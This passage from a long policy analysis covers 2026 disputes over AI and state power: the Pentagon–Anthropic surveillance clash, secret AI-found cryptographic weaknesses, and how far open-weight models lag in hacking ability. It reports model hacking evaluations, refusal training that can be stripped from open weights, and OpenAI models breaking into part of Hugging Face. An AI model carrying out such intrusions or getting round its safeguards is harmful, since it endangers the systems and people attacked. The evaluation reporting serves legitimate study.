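There is even less evidence for a claim about a protester database. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Maine told a woman filming him that she would go into a database and was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security denied that such a database exists. The video shows that the agent made the threat, which could frighten people away from protests even if the database does not exist.

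There is no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude to monitor Americans. Anthropic cannot see the department's requests, so outsiders can infer very little from the company's silence on this point.

### Who should set the limit

The government argues that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and funds the military, and nobody elected Dario Amodei. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company". On this view, a company that makes fighter jets should not choose their targets. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which would be hard to accept in the middle of an attack.

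"Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, and an analyst following a foreign spy may need to search a large collection that includes Americans. The department also does not want to discover during an emergency that its supplier defines the term differently. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the California court underestimated the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

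These are good reasons for the department to end a contract, but much weaker reasons for it to tell unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another.

Anthropic's answer is that following the law is not enough when the law is out of date. It can also claim to know better than the department where its model fails. Its limit on autonomous weapons rests largely on a technical judgement that a manufacturer is well placed to make. The limit on surveillance is mostly a political judgement about privacy, on which the company has no special authority. That limit also protected only Americans. The contract allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so a dissident in another country would not have been protected.

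One company's refusal also can't do much if its competitors agree. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A refusal can delay a surveillance programme or embarrass the officials behind it, and OpenAI's amendment suggests that public pressure can even improve a rival's contract. But each of these protections lasts only until the next negotiation, and there will be many negotiations as new models are released.

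Citizens had no part in the negotiations. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft terms by email for three months, and by Michael's account they nearly reached a deal. If they had, two people would have decided how far the military could use Claude to study Americans, in wording the public might never have read. The two sides could later have agreed to change that wording. An ordinary citizen would probably have had no right to sue over a breach, because the contract would have been between the company and the government.

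The lawsuits let outsiders comment on the dispute but not decide it. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to address the importance of Anthropic's advocacy for limits on AI. Former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians also filed briefs supporting the company. The courts had to decide whether the department had treated Anthropic lawfully, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave an agency free to buy the protest data and analyse it with another company's model.

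Congress could close that gap for every agency and AI company at once. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The bill would have blocked the purchase in the example, but agencies could still have used AI to combine records they had lawfully collected in other ways. Protecting protesters from that would also require a rule on what an agency may do with data it already holds, and a way for someone outside the agency to check that the agency follows it.

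## The cryptographic weaknesses that two companies and the US government kept secret

A company can withhold a discovery as well as a model. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

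The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand the quantum computers that may one day break older encryption. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems earlier.

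A mathematical discovery is harder to contain than an AI model. Someone who steals a frontier model still needs expensive hardware to run it, but a mathematical method might fit in a few pages, and other people can discover it independently.

### What the public learned

Three days earlier, the US government's NSA, CISA and Office of the National Cyber Director had also warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration the same day. Britain's cybersecurity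 agency then confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat.

In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency never says anyone has weakened these methods. The NSA suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot move yet.

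Specialists searched this guidance for clues. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Valsorda, who had reproduced Claude's discovery about the curve seeds in October. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 were probably much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because the NSA had another reason to want the listed methods gone, which is that none of them are currently approved for national security systems. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

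The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Cryptographers call a method "broken" when an attack needs fewer steps than the method's designers promised, even if nobody could afford to run it. The best attack known to the public on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose an attacker could perform a billion billion (10^18) steps a second:

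| Steps the attack needs | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | Two weeks |

Cryptographers would consider P-256 broken by an attack that took 2^100 steps, but everyone's messages would still be safe for now. Such an attack would be consistent with what *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, which is that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outsiders do not know how many steps the secret attacks need or whether they apply to P-256.

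### Why a standard takes longer to repair than a product

Security researchers usually handle a new flaw through coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder privately tells whoever maintains the product.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw and writes a patch.
3. The two agree on a date for publication.
4. The maintainer releases the patch and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the details, so that others can check the repair and look for similar mistakes.

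This works well for a bug in a browser, because one company made the mistake and can correct it. But a weakness in a standard affects every program that follows the standard correctly. NIST can recommend a different algorithm, but it can't install the new one on a bank's servers or a customer's phone.

Both ends of a connection must also support the same algorithm, so a bank has to add the new one and keep the old one until its customers have updated their phones. If the bank then forgets to switch off the old algorithm, an attacker may be able to force connections back to it, as the FREAK attack did with export-grade RSA. Some devices have the old algorithm built into a chip, so their owners must buy new hardware.

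In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. Their most important systems must change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their migration around 2027. NIST has promised a faster timetable. Coordinated disclosure normally delays publication by months, but if the companies wait for the last federal system to migrate, they will have to keep their methods secret for most of a decade.

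### What early knowledge is worth

People who learn of a weakness early have more time to replace the affected encryption. The companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, according to VandeHei, while a hospital could not have started replacing its encryption before the December warning. Cloudflare's briefing may have helped the many websites it serves. But Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, which many programs depend on, appears to have worked from the NSA's public guidance. Soghoian understands that people who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Nobody has published a list of these people or explained who chose them.

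Changing encryption early also limits how many sensitive messages an eavesdropper can copy and later read, although a warning can't protect messages sent before it arrives. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If an attack becomes practical in year z, and a secret matters for x years, then messages sent since year z − x will still be worth reading. Suppose the attack becomes practical at the start of 2032, and a clinic must protect its records for ten years. If the clinic changes its encryption in mid-2027, an eavesdropper could have five and a half years of records that are still sensitive. If it changes at the end of 2034, the eavesdropper could have 13 years of them.

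People who know about the weaknesses early might also be able to read other people's traffic. If an attack were practical, it would help the NSA read messages from governments that had not yet changed their encryption. There is no public evidence that the attacks are practical enough for this, or that the NSA, Anthropic or OpenAI has used the findings to read anyone's messages. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, but only people with access to classified information can answer.

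The NSA's public warning is evidence against the most suspicious explanation, that the agency cared only about exploiting the weakness, because such an agency would not want the whole world to replace its encryption. But the NSA may have given up little by issuing the warning, since two companies already knew enough to warn the public themselves. An agency that understands the attack could also benefit for years from the governments and companies that are last to replace their encryption, even while it sincerely helps American hospitals to do so first.

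### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic had handled two other sets of cryptographic results much more openly. On July 28, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack by Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK. NIST was considering HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message), as a post-quantum standard. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No working system depended on HAWK, and its designers withdrew it on July 29, PostQuantum.com reported.

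The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing within hours whether it recovered the secret keys. Anthropic's other July result was harder to check. It sped up an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but the attack was still far too slow to run. A computer can check a proof that such an attack would work, but human experts must still check that the theorem describes the real cipher.

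On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Certain points are easy to find with the secret key and hard to find without it. Many schemes use lattices with extra structure, which makes the keys shorter but may also help an attacker. One of the papers describes an attack on some of these structured lattices, but the attack would require a quantum computer.

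Before publication, Anthropic showed the work to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. The panel concluded that the attack did not break the new standards, though it expected the attack to improve.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | December findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything in use depend on it? | No | Yes, but the attack needs a quantum computer | Yes |
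| Did named outsiders review it? | Anyone could | The review group, before publication | The British agency confirmed it, but no panel has reported |
| What did the public get? | The attack | The papers | A warning without details |

The difference in treatment is mostly reasonable. Publishing the HAWK attack endangered nobody, while a method for attacking today's encryption could endanger almost everyone. But secret findings need an outside panel more than published ones do, because the public can't test them. If the December attacks are too slow to run, even someone who has the method will need expert judgement to tell whether it works. A panel could examine the details in private and publish its view of how urgent the danger is, as the review group did for the lattice papers.

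In its December 3 statement, NIST said it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian points out that the agency seems to be discussing the published lattice work and not the secret findings.

### The pause and the proposed rules

The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team at each company that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks before rumours of a breakthrough spread online, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

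Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused too. Its sources say that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to the version Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. Anthropic published the lattice papers during this period, so the pause apparently did not cover publishing finished work.

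The NSA is now considering longer-lasting rules and has shared them with the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency would also get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

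A first look would change coordinated disclosure by requiring a company that found a weakness in a foreign encryption standard to tell the NSA, America's main codebreaking agency, before it told the people who could replace the standard. Unless the rule also set a deadline for warning those people, the NSA could use the weakness in the meantime. The clearance rule could exclude many of the people who understand the subject best. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

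OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that officials were right in this case to decide "who sees what when", because encryption affects national security so strongly. VandeHei also considers the NSA's involvement sensible and proactive, but describes it as something like "a secret regulatory regime". He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without public explanation.

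### Whether research should slow down

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wants companies to disclose cryptographic findings carefully but opposes slowing the research. Her central point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) is that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this essay approvingly in their joint statement, which does not mention that both companies have reportedly stopped this research.

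The two companies' experience supports Goldwasser's view. They found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, which weakens the case for any "nobody but us" policy. They have not said whether they found the same ones, and two American companies with similar models are a small sample. But one of Reuters' sources cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that is roughly right, Chinese researchers could soon have models as capable as those that found these weaknesses, long before most systems have changed their encryption.

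The case for secrecy is strongest for the attack methods themselves, because no patch is ready and publishing them would immediately help criminals and spy agencies. Even if a rival will eventually find the same method, an extra year would let many important systems switch to different cryptography. Goldwasser's call for careful disclosure is compatible with keeping the methods secret for this purpose.

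Withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to justify, although confirming them would help attackers work out where to look and might cause more panic. Capable attackers can read the NSA's guidance as closely as Valsorda did, while a small utility that has to decide which systems to replace first probably can't. Soghoian fears that the uncertainty will push organisations into rushed upgrades that cost more and knock important systems offline.

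The argument for pausing research, by contrast, is that each new result gives a thief more to take. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. That is a good reason to improve security, and perhaps to stop work briefly while doing so, but a weaker reason for permanent limits that foreign laboratories do not have to follow. Castro (2026) warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that such limits could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

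A long pause would also come at a bad time, because the government is asking everyone to adopt algorithms that researchers have had fewer years to attack. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) found the NSA's advice surprising for this reason. Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is still choosing its new ones. HAWK's designers lost a candidate standard because of the attack on it, but if researchers had found the attack ten years after adoption, every user of HAWK would have needed another migration.

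## What excluded countries and companies did, and the role of open-weight models

The value of a head start depends on how long everyone else takes to catch up. Most people not on the partner lists live outside the United States, and some of them run governments, central banks and power companies. They could bargain for access or turn to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without permission from the US government or an AI company.

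### Which governments got access

Foreign access was still uneven on June 3, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an analysis by the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had received the model early enough to publish test results in April. The EU had to negotiate, and had only recently said that Anthropic was offering access. OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. Regulators can learn from a briefing how serious the danger is, but they can't use it to find the flaws in a particular bank's software.

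Most other governments and central banks had neither model. On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, which probably left most countries without a member. People in those countries still benefited from patches to Windows, but a tax office there could not use Mythos to examine its own custom software.

Chatham House says "middle powers", meaning countries with some influence but no frontier AI of their own, can align with the United States or China, offering public data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. This has some merit, because the next leap in hacking ability will probably come from one of those two countries. But Chatham House warned that alignment would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

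Nine days later, US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off allies as well as rivals. The direct damage was probably small, since the controls lasted 18 days and foreigners could still use other American models. Allied governments had more reason to worry about the precedent, because one cabinet member had withdrawn access by letter and no agreement with Anthropic could have prevented it.

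The other option is for middle powers to coordinate. The EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others already share information about AI risks through a loose network, and Chatham House proposes strengthening it with teams that respond to attacks across borders. As a bloc, these countries could also bargain with AI companies, which want their trust as customers. Coordination would help them share warnings and expertise but give them little leverage over the US government, which had just overruled Anthropic on who could use the company's models.

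Chatham House also recalls how WannaCry ended in 2017, when a young researcher found a "kill switch" that stopped it from spreading. Governments drawing up a list of defenders could easily have overlooked that researcher.

### How far behind open models are in general ability

On June 16, four days after the cut-off, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. A foreign company that had lost access to Fable 5 could therefore download a model about six months behind the frontier and keep it permanently.

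Other measurements of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in 2026 range from about three to eight months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

That test is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year.

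In May, CAISI put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. CAISI used a formula similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index's and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

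DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate was longer mainly because it used different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. Neither organization is neutral, since CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead and DeepSeek wants customers. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible.

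*How far behind are open models* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they can see, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than other developers.

The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first matched the best open one. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, then drops suddenly.

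The lag between open and closed models has been fairly steady for years. Epoch AI's average was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about open models. It estimates that they lag by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. A few recent releases are weak evidence for that projection, and Mozilla campaigns for open software. So far, outsiders have kept getting capabilities a few months late and have never had them first.

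### How far behind they are in hacking

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability, because a developer can train it specifically to find flaws. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in overall ability but hacked as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, some suitable for novices and others for experts, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a longer simulation, "The Last Ones", in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. During most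 of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong but are sometimes worse at applying their skills to unfamiliar work. Anthropic sells closed models, but his explanation fits the results. AISI treats the longer simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

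AISI also cautioned that its figures did not show how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A July test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave a partial answer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in 20 attempts on average.

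Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by Z.ai's figures, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability shows a larger gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had been half a year earlier.

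| Measurement in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best available each day | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
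| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

For planning a defence, six months is a sensible estimate of the lag in hacking ability. A large software company can do a lot in that time, but those in the earlier example who take nine months to make repairs would still be exposed.

### The lead inside laboratories and the limits on public models

All these figures compare models that the public can use or that testers can examine. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason.

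On December 3, Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind Fable 5, which had reached the same score on June 9. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, on April 7. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as well as Fable 5, Ergo was about 240 days behind what the first Glasswing partners had, and even further behind what Anthropic's own staff had, since they got the model before anyone else.

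Early government access, which could have been 42 days for GPT-5.6, adds to this gap. The companies' unreleased models have also produced discoveries that no public benchmark measures, such as the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December.

However, the practical gap can be smaller than the measured one for defenders who have not passed a company's checks, because a model that is six months behind and will help is more useful to them than a better one that refuses. After OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported.

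### The campaign to keep open weights legal

In July, the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers who "distil" American models, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Administration officials suspected that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5.

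Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports doubts that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3 and was switched off for about half of that time, so it is unlikely to have been the main source, though Moonshot might have used older Claude models. If distillation does help open developers, it helps them follow the frontier more than overtake it, because somebody has to build the stronger model first.

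Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. The company sells chips to the companies that run these models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The signatories argued that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also wanted customers to be able to control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic did not, but said it opposed a ban on open-weight models. Masnick, a longtime critic of technology regulation, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

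Anthropic sold access to closed models and had never released an open-weight one, so restrictions on open weights could help it commercially. But its concern about open weights also fit its reasons for creating Project Glasswing, because publishing the weights is the surest way to release a model without safeguards.

The White House initially decided to leave open models out of its voluntary review, according to three people familiar with the policy cited on August 5 in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a *Wired* report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level abilities.

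If open-weight models are exempt from review, developers can release them without any government test, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Including them would catch some dangerous American releases, but a voluntary American review cannot oblige a Chinese company to take part. Including them could even strengthen Chinese models' position if American developers became slower to publish their own.

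Z.ai introduced a small trusted-partner scheme of its own. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence with few restrictions, so anyone could use the same model without applying for access. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such strong hacking capabilities.

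Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and declined it. The debate then moved to who may use Chinese models. The Record reported that on November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report listing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies adopting them. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

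A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so it can use a Chinese model without sending any data to China. But the model might contain hidden weaknesses, or write flawed code in certain circumstances, and testers could miss both. The chairs' proposal is therefore easier to defend for a power grid than for a restaurant delivery app.

Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the House report, which made it easier to estimate how far behind users would be if they avoided Chinese models. By Raschka's figures, Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A water utility without early access to American frontier models would be about six months behind the public frontier if it could not use Chinese models, rather than about three.

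### Amodei's speed limit and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different restriction, which would slow the leading companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, set out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
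- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would restrict the use of AI to build better AI.
- Government and industry would pace progress at the frontier.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government might be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first.

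According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before a new model can help improve its successor. Lotz (2026) also reports the training delay, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The speed limit addresses one way a lead can sustain itself. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model with its existing tools, but only four with its newest model. While it waits to use the newest model, its staff work at two-thirds of the faster pace, so each day of waiting delays the next model by a third of a day. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 20 to 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by about five. The legal version would slow the leader noticeably but would not remove a three-month lead.

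David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September that companies should be liable for harm their products cause instead of seeking approval from regulators. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks also said that safety was up to developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

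Audits and risk assessments are the parts of the plan most open to this charge because much of their cost is fixed. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Officials could also help an established company by using the power to block training against a challenger, and the administration had already chosen trusted partners without publishing its criteria.

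The speed limit itself would mainly slow companies that have a frontier model and use it for their own research, as Anthropic does. A company several months behind could keep working with tools already available, so the limit is a poor example of regulatory capture. Whether the whole package would protect incumbents depends on details such as the size of company it covers, whether it applies to open-weight developers, and whether a court could review a decision to block a model.

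Liability is also hard to enforce in these cases. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. If it was an open-weight model that somebody had modified, the developer would have no logs of its use and might be in a country where the hospital could not collect damages.

Others criticised Amodei for asking too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. The measured lag supports the claim that the lead is too short, because if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept their recent pace, the lead would disappear within months.

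### What open weights can balance

Open-weight models limit the power of companies and governments that ration access. Once people have copied the weights, no supplier can withdraw them, change them or see what users ask. The exiled journalists' support group that would struggle to qualify for OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use GLM-5.2 to analyse spyware without proving its identity to anyone. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that a long run of The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they matched.

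Attackers get the same benefits. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. AISI found that the safeguards on the open models it tested barely hindered its work. Researchers at the company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

A model can also be dangerous well after it falls behind the frontier. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the organization's researchers used GLM-5.3 to do this for six Firefox releases. The model produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. With one of them, an attacker could take files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a website.

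The evidence that open models have caused a disaster is much weaker. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been mostly fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 similarly capable, and little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, and by October 30 Lambert was less comfortable with the word "fine". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still expects companies to get through this, but at a high cost and with a period of turbulence. Nobody has shown how many of the October hacks involved open models, so the hacks neither confirm nor refute Lambert's original prediction.

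Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees the company's use of GLM-5.2 as evidence that open models can stop attacks on a large scale. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has many AI specialists who could use a downloaded model during an emergency, so its success is weak evidence of what a rural hospital could do.

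Computing power adds to the advantage of large organisations. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. Real networks have alarms, so an attacker might not get 22 attempts, but a bank can attack a copy of its own network as often as it likes and close every route that works.

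GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even at one byte each, it needs 320 gigabytes of memory just to load. A small organisation can rent the hardware for an occasional job. A security agency with its own data centre can run thousands of copies all day, and a large software firm can do the same across all its code. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same model, but organisations with more hardware can get more work from it.

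Open weights may help least when a government wants to monitor its own citizens. A protester can download the same model as a government agency, but won't have records about the agency comparable to the location records it holds on citizens. Open weights also weaken the protection that a supplier can offer by refusing certain uses. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but an agency can run an open-weight model without negotiating with its developer.

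## The argument that exclusive access could let a small group seize power

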